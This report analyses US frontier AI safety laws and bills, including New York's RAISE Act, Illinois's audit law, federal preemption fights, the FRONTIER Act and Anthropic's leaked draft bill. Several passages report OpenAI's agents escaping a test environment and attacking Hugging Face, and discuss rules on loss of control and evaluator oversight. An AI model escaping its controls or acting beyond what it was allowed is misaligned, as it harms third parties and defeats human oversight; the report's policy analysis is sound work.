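Anthropic had not taken an official position when the bill passed, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. But Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill on X. He wrote that the company had given the sponsors feedback and still had concerns "despite improvements". He wanted state bills to be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive", though he would have preferred a single national rule.

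Clark's least accurate complaint was that multi-million-dollar fines for minor, technical violations were "a real risk to smaller companies". Bores replied that "an army of lobbyists" was spreading the same falsehood about startups, and that the bill covered only a few companies with very large budgets. The bill's text supports Bores. Some covered companies might have few staff or no revenue, and Transformer suggested Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence as an example. A $10 million fine would hurt such a company more than it would hurt Google, but most people wouldn't call a company small if it can spend $100 million on computing power.

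Clark's argument about the fines was stronger. The bill required courts to set penalties according to severity, and Bores said that courts normally reserve the maximum for severe violations. But the bill set no lower maximum for paperwork errors, so a large fine for a small breach was legally possible, though unlikely.

Clark also complained that a company might not get a chance to correct a deficient plan before the state penalised it. He was right that the text had no such grace period. Bores defended the omission, saying that a right to correct violations would make enforcement "effectively toothless" and could make it uneven. Legislators could have met both concerns by allowing a grace period for late or incomplete documents but not for dangerous releases.

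Clark's last objection was that the definition of a safety incident was too broad and the 72-hour deadline too short, so companies would report trivial events and be distracted from serious ones. One clause did include any case of a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, which AI agents often do harmlessly. However, an incident counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and companies could reasonably disagree about what met that test. Bores answered that financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents and that a short initial report was enough. The bill required only the date, a brief description and the reason the incident qualified.

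None of these objections concerned the ban on dangerous releases, the part of the bill that went furthest beyond transparency.

Some safety advocates were furious. One wrote that no plausible account of how Anthropic makes AI safer was compatible with "opposing and misrepresenting this bill", and urged the company's capabilities researchers to stop work. Anthropic had no official position on the bill, so "opposing" was too strong. The Computer & Communications Industry Association did oppose it and called for a veto, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. "Misrepresenting" was a fair description of the remark about smaller companies, which also helped the bill's opponents, who were running advertisements that called RAISE bad for startups.

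### What Governor Hochul signed

In New York, the governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. Industry groups used the months before Governor Kathy Hochul's decision to lobby against RAISE. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements against RAISE and other New York bills.

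Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to Wikipedia's article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment published by the New York State Senate replaced the whole June text.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
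| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Safety plan | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Must describe the developer's own approach in detail |
| Incidents to report | Include escapes, thefts and failed controls that show an increased risk | Mostly those that cause death, injury or catastrophe |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
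| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | For any violation | Not provided for |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The amendment weakened the law overall, but it added an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can require further reports and disclosures from developers. Large developers must file a statement with the office that includes their main owners, and must pay the office's running costs. Anthropic had similarly asked California to let regulators update SB 53's rules.

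The new threshold greatly reduces the obligations of the startup with $80 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in research spending. If it spent $300 million of its research budget on computing power to train one frontier model, the June bill would have imposed every duty on it and a fine of up to $10 million for violations. Under the amended law, as under SB 53, it has only the lighter duties, and the attorney general cannot fine it for neglecting them.

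The lower fines matter more for the largest companies. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in under three hours and $30 million in a little over a day.

New York may also have missed an early warning because the amended law defines an incident more narrowly. If Hochul had signed the June bill unchanged on the same day, it would have been in force by late March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents' escape from a test environment looks like a critical failure of technical controls, which the June bill would probably have required OpenAI to report within 72 hours. The amended law's definition is nearly the same as SB 53's, and the law had not yet taken effect at the time of the attack.

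Anthropic formally endorsed SB 53, but its final view of RAISE is less clear. Its later conduct suggests that it could accept the amended law. Five months after Hochul signed RAISE, Anthropic was supporting an Illinois bill with the same revenue threshold, the same fines and the same 72-hour deadline, which Clark had called very short. The Illinois bill also used the narrower definition of an incident, which addressed much of his complaint about unnecessary reports.

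### Illinois adds an outside audit

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, a liability shield that Anthropic called a "get-out-of-jail-free card", while Anthropic backed SB 3261, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). SB 3261 required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

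Legislators announced SB 315, the bill that became law, on 13 May. Both companies supported it. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Its main duties take effect in 2028.

SB 315 follows the pattern of the California and New York laws, with what the law firm DLA Piper (2026) called "the prominent exception" of its audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departure from the developer's duties. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary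 and a redacted copy.

The Illinois law also requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously within the company and to update them monthly on the investigation. New York's law has no whistleblower rules. Illinois also bars its cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

The industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. SB 315 mainly requires auditors to check whether the company followed the law and its own plan. This is closer to ordinary compliance work than deciding whether a model is safe, which weakens TechNet's objection.

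That also limits what the audits can achieve. An audit might have settled the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI, but a developer whose plan contains weak tests for biological weapons could still pass by following it. In WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the Illinois bill, called the law "a huge step forward" but wanted outside evaluators to judge the risks of the models themselves.

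### Amodei's claims about Illinois and five other states

In December 2026, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's lobbying in a long post replying to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had written that the company's leaders talked sensibly about safety law but that it was time to judge Anthropic by its actions. Amodei said he believed Anthropic had played a key role in enacting the country's strongest law, in Illinois. He added that after SB 53 the company had promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, according to the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026).

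Compared with California and New York, Illinois does have the strongest law, because neither of the other states requires an audit. The evidence for Anthropic's role in the law is good but incomplete. Anthropic says it was the first lab to support SB 315, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic had already opposed the liability shield, and Capitol News Illinois reported that legislators amended the audit rules partly in response to the company's concerns. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information.

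But the same amendments also addressed concerns from the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and a state agency. OpenAI supported the bill too, and no House member voted against it. The audits had already appeared in one of Didech's earlier bills, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, so Anthropic did not bring the idea to SB 315 at the last minute. The record shows that Anthropic was an early and useful supporter, but not that the bill would have failed or lost its audits without the company.

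Of the five other states, Massachusetts offers the best support for Amodei's claim. A proposal in its Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models' catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. This would be stricter than SB 53 and Illinois's audits, since the evaluators would examine the danger itself. Anthropic's break with Google and OpenAI over the proposal fits Amodei's account.

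The claim about Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana rests on Amodei's word. None of the five states had enacted a comparable law by July 2026, when Davis Wright Tremaine counted Illinois as the third state to do so in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The claim could still be true, because Amodei said only that Anthropic had promoted the bills. Anthropic's draft federal bill would have overridden all three state laws that did pass, as Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

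### The three state laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties apply to | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk assessments; report critical incidents within 15 days | Same, but report within 72 hours and file an ownership statement | Same as New York, plus the audit |
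| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff | None in the act | Safety staff |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Main duties from January 2028 |

Encode defended the June version of RAISE as written, while Anthropic's Clark wanted narrower definitions and objected to its fines, its deadline and the lack of a grace period. Anthropic's July 2025 framework was stricter about coverage than the laws that followed, since it would have included companies with very high research spending but little revenue. But it would not have covered every company that the June bill did, for example one that had spent $150 million on computing power but had neither large revenue nor a billion-dollar research budget.

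In Illinois, Anthropic and the Secure AI Project both supported SB 315 and its audits, though Wisor already wanted the next law to go further. Anthropic took a stricter position than OpenAI on the liability shield, and it disagreed with both OpenAI and Google in Massachusetts. In New York and Illinois, Anthropic did not publicly ask for a tougher rule on catastrophic risk than the safety groups were seeking.

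## Federal override of state law

Congress could void Illinois's audit rule and the disclosure laws in California and New York with a single statute. This kind of override is called preemption. It can be express, meaning that the statute has a clause naming the state laws it displaces, or implied. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) describes two kinds of implied preemption. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add rules. Conflict preemption applies when it is impossible to obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

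### What an override does to a state audit rule

A federal floor displaces state standards weaker than the federal one but allows stricter ones. ChangeLab Solutions gives the Clean Water Act's pollution standards as an example. A ceiling rules out stricter state standards too. A moratorium stops states from regulating without setting a federal rule instead. A narrow override displaces state law only on subjects that Congress names.

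Whether Illinois's yearly outside audit would survive depends on which kind of law Congress passes.

| Hypothetical federal law | Illinois's yearly audit |
|---|---|
| Floor: developers must publish a safety plan, and states may ask for more | Survives |
| Ceiling: developers must publish a safety plan, and states may not ask for more | Falls, leaving only the published plan |
| Moratorium: states may not regulate AI, and Congress adds no rule | Falls, along with any state duty to publish a plan |
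| Narrow override that covers only incident reports | Survives |
| Narrow override that covers audits and creates a federal audit | Falls, but developers face the federal audit |

How much state law a federal law overrides depends largely on its savings clauses, which list what it leaves alone. According to a Duke University guide (2022), a federal floor combines an express override with a savings clause for stricter state rules. Another kind protects lawsuits. If Congress took over audit rules and included this kind of clause, Illinois could no longer require an audit, but people harmed by a model could still sue its developer under state law.

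Congress has seldom overridden state laws on a new technology without replacing them with a federal rule, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper. In the late 1980s, food manufacturers facing a mass of state labelling bills asked Congress for a single standard. Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change. The Supreme Court has also held that Congress may forbid states to legislate in a field only if it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private parties involved.

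### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans put a moratorium into President Trump's budget bill. Section 43201(c) would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. It covered any state law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, with exceptions for laws of general application and a few others. LawAI compared it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. A moratorium as broad as the one on AI would have barred states from regulating airplanes at all.

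Safety advocates and Anthropic both opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) reviewed state laws in five areas, from children's online safety to the government's own use of AI, and warned that the moratorium could leave a "regulatory vacuum" in several of them. Civil rights and consumer groups had already written to Congress in May. Their letter, NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), was mostly about hiring, housing, healthcare, policing and lending, where states had begun to protect residents from automated decisions.

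Dario Amodei publicly opposed the freeze and called for a national transparency standard. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he suggested that states pass narrow disclosure rules in the meantime, which would give way once Congress acted. He agreed with the advocates in opposing a moratorium, but he accepted that a federal law might later displace the state ones. The consumer groups had little reason to accept that, since a federal law on catastrophic risk would not address biased hiring algorithms.

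The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, called this a clear rejection but also saw persistent pressure to move authority to Washington. Senators who wanted a strong federal law that states could not exceed had as much reason to strike the provision as those who wanted to leave AI to the states, so the margin does not show that the Senate opposed federal override in general.

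### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of an override tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. In November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and his administration was considering an executive order against state AI laws. House members objected to both plans in a letter released by Rep. Matsui's office (2025). They said the order would threaten states' federal funding to coerce them into abandoning their laws. The defence bill's text, published on 7 December, contained no override.

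Trump signed the order that month. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but a president cannot repeal state laws by order, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits, federal funding and persuasion. The Justice Department set up a task force on 9 January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2026). The foundation concluded that actually overriding those laws would need a bipartisan compromise in Congress. Trump also said he would withhold broadband funds from states whose AI laws his administration judged harmful to American dominance.

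The White House also lobbied state legislators. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that many states turned to companion chatbot rules as a safer choice because the order exempted child safety. But the pressure did not stop laws on catastrophic risk. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law the next year.

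In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws, which the order could not do. Its framework recommended overriding laws that "impose undue burdens", with exceptions for several categories, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What each side would trade

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that frontier safety was "best addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations", but that AI development would not pause until Washington agreed. Its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed any override unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework. It also called for a "surgical" override that left child safety, consumer protection and other subjects to the states. Anthropic's own draft bill, leaked in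 October, would have displaced the three state laws, though by November Amodei said he preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed.

One good reason to want national rules for model development is that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a rule in one large state can affect customers in all fifty. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the case for federal regulation was strongest in this area, partly because the federal government was building expertise that states lacked. But they also found in 2025 that the feared chaos of conflicting state laws had not occurred.

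A year later, the three state laws on frontier safety were still so similar that a company could satisfy all of them by reporting incidents on the shortest deadline and hiring the auditor that Illinois required. Doing so would cost much less than building three versions of a model.

Many advocates would therefore accept only a federal floor, which the coalition letter of September 2026 listed among its minimum demands. Others would consider trading state laws for federal ones. Bullock, of LawAI, thought it "a very reasonable compromise" to replace state laws on catastrophic risk with strong federal rules on the same subjects, and expected most of the AI safety community to support such a bill or stay neutral. His position is close to Anthropic's published condition. The two camps agree more in principle than their arguments about particular bills suggest, and they disagree most about how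 much Congress is likely to offer.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". In return, it would create federal requirements for disclosure, incident reporting and outside audits.

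The strongest part of the proposal was its requirement that large developers hire auditors, called "independent verification organizations", licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that these auditors would examine a developer twice a year, or more often if CAISI asked, and judge whether its safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The proposal would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, whose current appropriation is $15 million, according to Lori Trahan's office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

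If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, Illinois would have lost the audits it had planned for 2028 and 2029. Each large developer could have faced up to six federal audits in the three years after passage, though probably fewer, because CAISI would first have had to write rules and license the auditors. The federal auditors would also have judged the risk itself, while Illinois's auditors mainly check compliance.

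Bullock also argued that the federal version could oversee auditors better. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors will compete to be the least troublesome, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules against this. Under the federal version, CAISI could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licences. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for disclosures. Bullock cited xAI's published framework, which complies with California's law but describes the company's precautions only in general terms.

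The draft left unclear what would happen to a developer whose auditors found its safeguards inadequate. It protected whistleblowers who reported a breach of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix both problems. The duties to disclose and to hire auditors would expire after three years, like the freeze. If Congress let both lapse, federal law would no longer require audits, and states might have to pass their own laws again.

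### How much state law the draft would displace

The trade looks good for people who worry about catastrophe if they consider only audits, but the freeze covered far more. The draft defined development as everything a developer does to a model before deploying it, including setting training goals, adjusting the weights and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. A state could not have required a test or a permit before release.

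Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier safety laws and override a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks. "Federalize" understated the effect, since the states could no longer have enforced their own versions. Bullock's longer list included a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, Colorado's law on automated decisions, and some California privacy rules.

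Supporters of the draft replied that states could still regulate how companies deploy AI and how people use it. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, argued that this distinction fails in practice. A state that forbids chatbots from explaining how to build a bioweapon is regulating what a deployed product does, but the developer can comply only by training the model differently. The letter added that the override could block state enforcement without being upheld in court, because an attorney general with a small budget might drop a case likely to involve years of litigation over what counts as development.

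Case law gives this argument some support. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. Bullock expected courts to treat AI laws the same way and void any rule that a company could realistically obey only by changing how it develops models. Some state laws on child safety and chatbots might be void under that test. DLA Piper was less worried and thought rules for companion bots would survive.

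The letter overstated its case by denying that the draft was narrower than earlier attempts. The 2025 moratorium covered the use of AI as well as its development, lasted ten years and offered nothing in return. But if the sponsors meant to displace only the laws on their list, they could have named those laws in the draft. Bullock urged them to clarify the draft.

The freeze would also have covered laws that states had not yet written, which Bullock considered more important than the existing ones. California, New York and Illinois had passed weak laws partly as a basis for stronger ones. As models become more dangerous, states may be willing to pass rules in 2028 that were politically impossible in 2026, and states have so far acted much faster than Congress. The Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every four months shows how soon a state might want more than the draft offered. Trahan's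 office presented the three-year limit as a way to force Congress to revisit the subject, but Congress could also respond by extending the freeze.

State laws also give advocates bargaining power. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress is most likely to regulate when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one. A three-year freeze would remove that fear just when advocates wanted Congress to strengthen the law. But if advocates refuse every override, companies have less reason to accept a demanding federal bill. The critics had the better case on this draft, because it displaced state rules on subjects where it provided no federal protection. They would have had a much weaker case against a version that replaced only state audit and disclosure rules with federal ones.

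### Who supported it, and what became of it

Four other House members, two from each party, joined Obernolte and Trahan in releasing the draft. One of them, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, warned that fifty different state laws could make America fall behind China, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology firms, praised the draft, according to Insurance Journal (2026), but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists groups representing industry, civil society and labour among the opponents.

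Effective altruists were a small part of the opposition to the draft. House Democrats' own commission on AI rejected it within hours, saying that it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Public Citizen complained that it ignored discrimination, deepfakes and harm to young people's mental health. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that it would turn the existing floor of state laws into "a federal ceiling" (MacKenzie, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*). Carson's group, Encode, Public Citizen and others had spent the previous month collecting petitions in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, against an override. The Demand Progress letter had even broader support, including from the Service Employees International Union, musicians' groups and Economic Security California Action, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53.

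The draft also fell short of Anthropic's published conditions. The company wanted the government to have more authority to block or deter dangerous releases than any proposal then before Congress would have provided. It also wanted federal law to override state law only for the functions that the federal law took over, but the draft froze all development rules.

Trahan said on 9 June that something had to happen that year, and was open to changes. Many observers did not expect the draft to pass the House, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). On 23 July the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft that kept its audits, transparency reports and aim of uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national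 rules for advanced AI* (2026).

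## The power to block a dangerous model: Anthropic's leaked draft bill

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to stop developing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had called for such a power in June 2026, a month before the bill reached the House. But Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, would have made the power much harder to use.

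### The framework of June 2026

Anthropic wrote in its Advanced AI Framework that transparency alone was "not sufficient". It proposed duties for any developer that builds models requiring more than 10²⁵ operations to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. The spending test would cover the startup with $80 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in research spending, which escapes most duties in California and New York.

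A covered developer would test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the first three worse. It would publish a safety framework and system cards, much as SB 53 requires. It would also publish a risk report at least every six months, covering all the models it offers to customers and any much riskier ones it uses internally. Each report would estimate how much risk remained after the company's safeguards. SB 53 requires only summaries, but Anthropic wanted readers of the public version to reach roughly the same conclusion as someone with access to everything the company knew.

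Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, work with the company's most capable models, and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information. Anthropic foresaw that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, so it suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

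Under the framework, an agency could respond to a missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant remaining risk, by seeking fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. The danger did not have to be imminent. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for these remedies. In an emergency, the agency could impose temporary measures, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

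Anthropic would accept overriding state law only if the federal regime was at least as strong as this framework. The blocking section was a list of options, so it is hard to tell how strong a blocking power would have to be to meet that condition.

The framework also left a gap by borrowing SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The definition's clause on loss of control would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face a month later.

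### What the draft bill contained

Politico published the draft on 16 October. Anthropic's representatives had been quietly pitching it to lawmakers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said congressional offices had wanted to see what the framework could look like as a bill. He said the draft translated the framework's ideas but did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Amodei later admitted he had not read it.

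The draft would require developers to write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), an analysis from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu. Independent evaluators would examine the developers regularly. These evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own qualifications. Developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

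Stopping a model would normally take six steps:

1. An evaluator finds an imminent risk and reports it to Commerce within 72 hours.
2. Commerce prepares its own detailed case against the model, separate from the evaluator's findings.
3. The case must show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.
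4. Commerce takes the case to the federal district court in Washington, D.C.
5. The judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and must consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.
6. If Commerce wins, the judge orders the developer to suspend or restrict the model.

Judges often uphold a federal agency's technical judgement if it is reasonable, even when they might have decided differently. Under the draft's words "without deference", the judge would weigh the technical evidence afresh, so officials would have to persuade someone who might know nothing about AI that a disaster was close.

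The draft gave Commerce no authority to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other federal agency or official could suspend a model. The draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. It also tried to prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

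### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give larger companies more duties. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. These incidents include any loss of control, even if it hurts no one, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

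A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor every year, as in Illinois. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Only a very large developer must have a licensed evaluator judge, at least every six months, whether it has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The startup would need the compliance audit but not the outside risk assessment that Anthropic's framework would have required.

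The bill defines acceptable risk by comparing a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a higher chance of disaster than a less useful one.

If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

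| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' qualifications | Government standards, possibly licences | Commerce licences them | They certify themselves |
| Ground for blocking | A missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
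| Who can order it | An agency or a court, as lawmakers choose | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge |
| Court's role | Fast review | Can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides everything afresh |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review, with agency rules | Commerce writes and revises minimum standards | No power to set standards for evaluators or safe models |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
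| Other federal action | Not addressed | None over imminent catastrophic risk, even by the President | No other agency or official may suspend a model |
| State law | Gives way only to equally strong federal rules on the same functions | Gives way on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Gives way on the same subjects, and states may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage. Both also require the danger to be in some sense imminent before the government can stop a model. They differ most on who acts first, who vouches for the evaluators, and whether officials can strengthen the rules later.

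### Evaluators who certify themselves

Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. He had made much the same complaint about the Illinois law. Anthropic had described this danger in June and called it "evaluator shopping", but the draft left out the licensing that the framework had suggested exploring.

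A weak evaluator would do more damage under the draft than in Illinois, where auditors mainly check compliance. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the lab would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the lab. If the evaluator misses the danger or plays it down, Commerce gets no warning and may never learn it has a case to take to court.

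The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem by licensing evaluators. To get a licence, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. Commerce must revoke the licence if models that the evaluator verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But developers still choose their evaluators, and the bill shields licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. The main penalty for a careless evaluator would be losing its licence, so the system depends on how well Commerce supervises evaluators.

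Cimino replied that Anthropic would make it clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators. That would help if a state wrote good standards, but a developer might then face several sets of them for the same evaluation, the kind of patchwork Anthropic had wanted federal law to prevent.

Others objected that Commerce could not improve the rules as AI changed, since under the draft only Congress could make them stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, argued that a law that overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Hashim called the rigidity "indefensible" given how fast Anthropic itself expects AI to progress. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI systems might be fully able to improve themselves the following year. According to Hashim, Cimino suggested that the company's future proposals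 would address some of the criticisms unrelated to preemption.

The FRONTIER Act is more flexible, but not in every respect. Commerce must issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. It can raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but it cannot lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress will have to extend the law to cover those models.

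Hashim also found some improvements in Anthropic's draft. He preferred its rules on company security to those in the FRONTIER Act, and credited it with ways to handle containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act's text does not mention automated research.

### Going to a judge first

Nathan Calvin, now Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He complained, among other things, that it required the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. Commerce would have to prove the second harm, so the judge would hear about it anyway. But the one-sided requirement would give a developer's lawyers a good argument for a narrower order or no order at all.

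Cimino defended the court's role, saying that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, so judges should apply "a meaningful standard". He wanted them to act quickly in emergencies, as they can when chemicals or workplaces pose urgent dangers. He accepted that too high a standard could make the power useless in a real emergency, and said the company was open to further discussion.

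Mowshowitz thought the comparison with workplace safety counted against the draft. Workplace safety officials also have to ask a judge, but they can get a temporary order without notifying the employer, which he described as stopping the activity first and arguing later. He added that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down immediately and the developer to be able to challenge the decision quickly in court.

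The FRONTIER Act provides only the first half of that. Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts may review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The developer can ask for a hearing, but the Secretary holds it or picks the officer who does. A company that earns $20 billion a year from one model could lose about $2.5 billion in 45 days before any judge considered whether the evidence justified the order. If the Secretary then let the order lapse, the company could never get a court to review that evidence. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but one might be enough to punish a company or frighten it into a concession.

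Anthropic's June framework included a better option than either bill: temporary measures that expire unless a court upholds them. These would stop a dangerous model immediately and still put the decision before a judge, which is close to what Mowshowitz wants. Neither side of the argument about the leaked draft would have to give up much to accept this option, though they would still have to agree on how long the measures could last.

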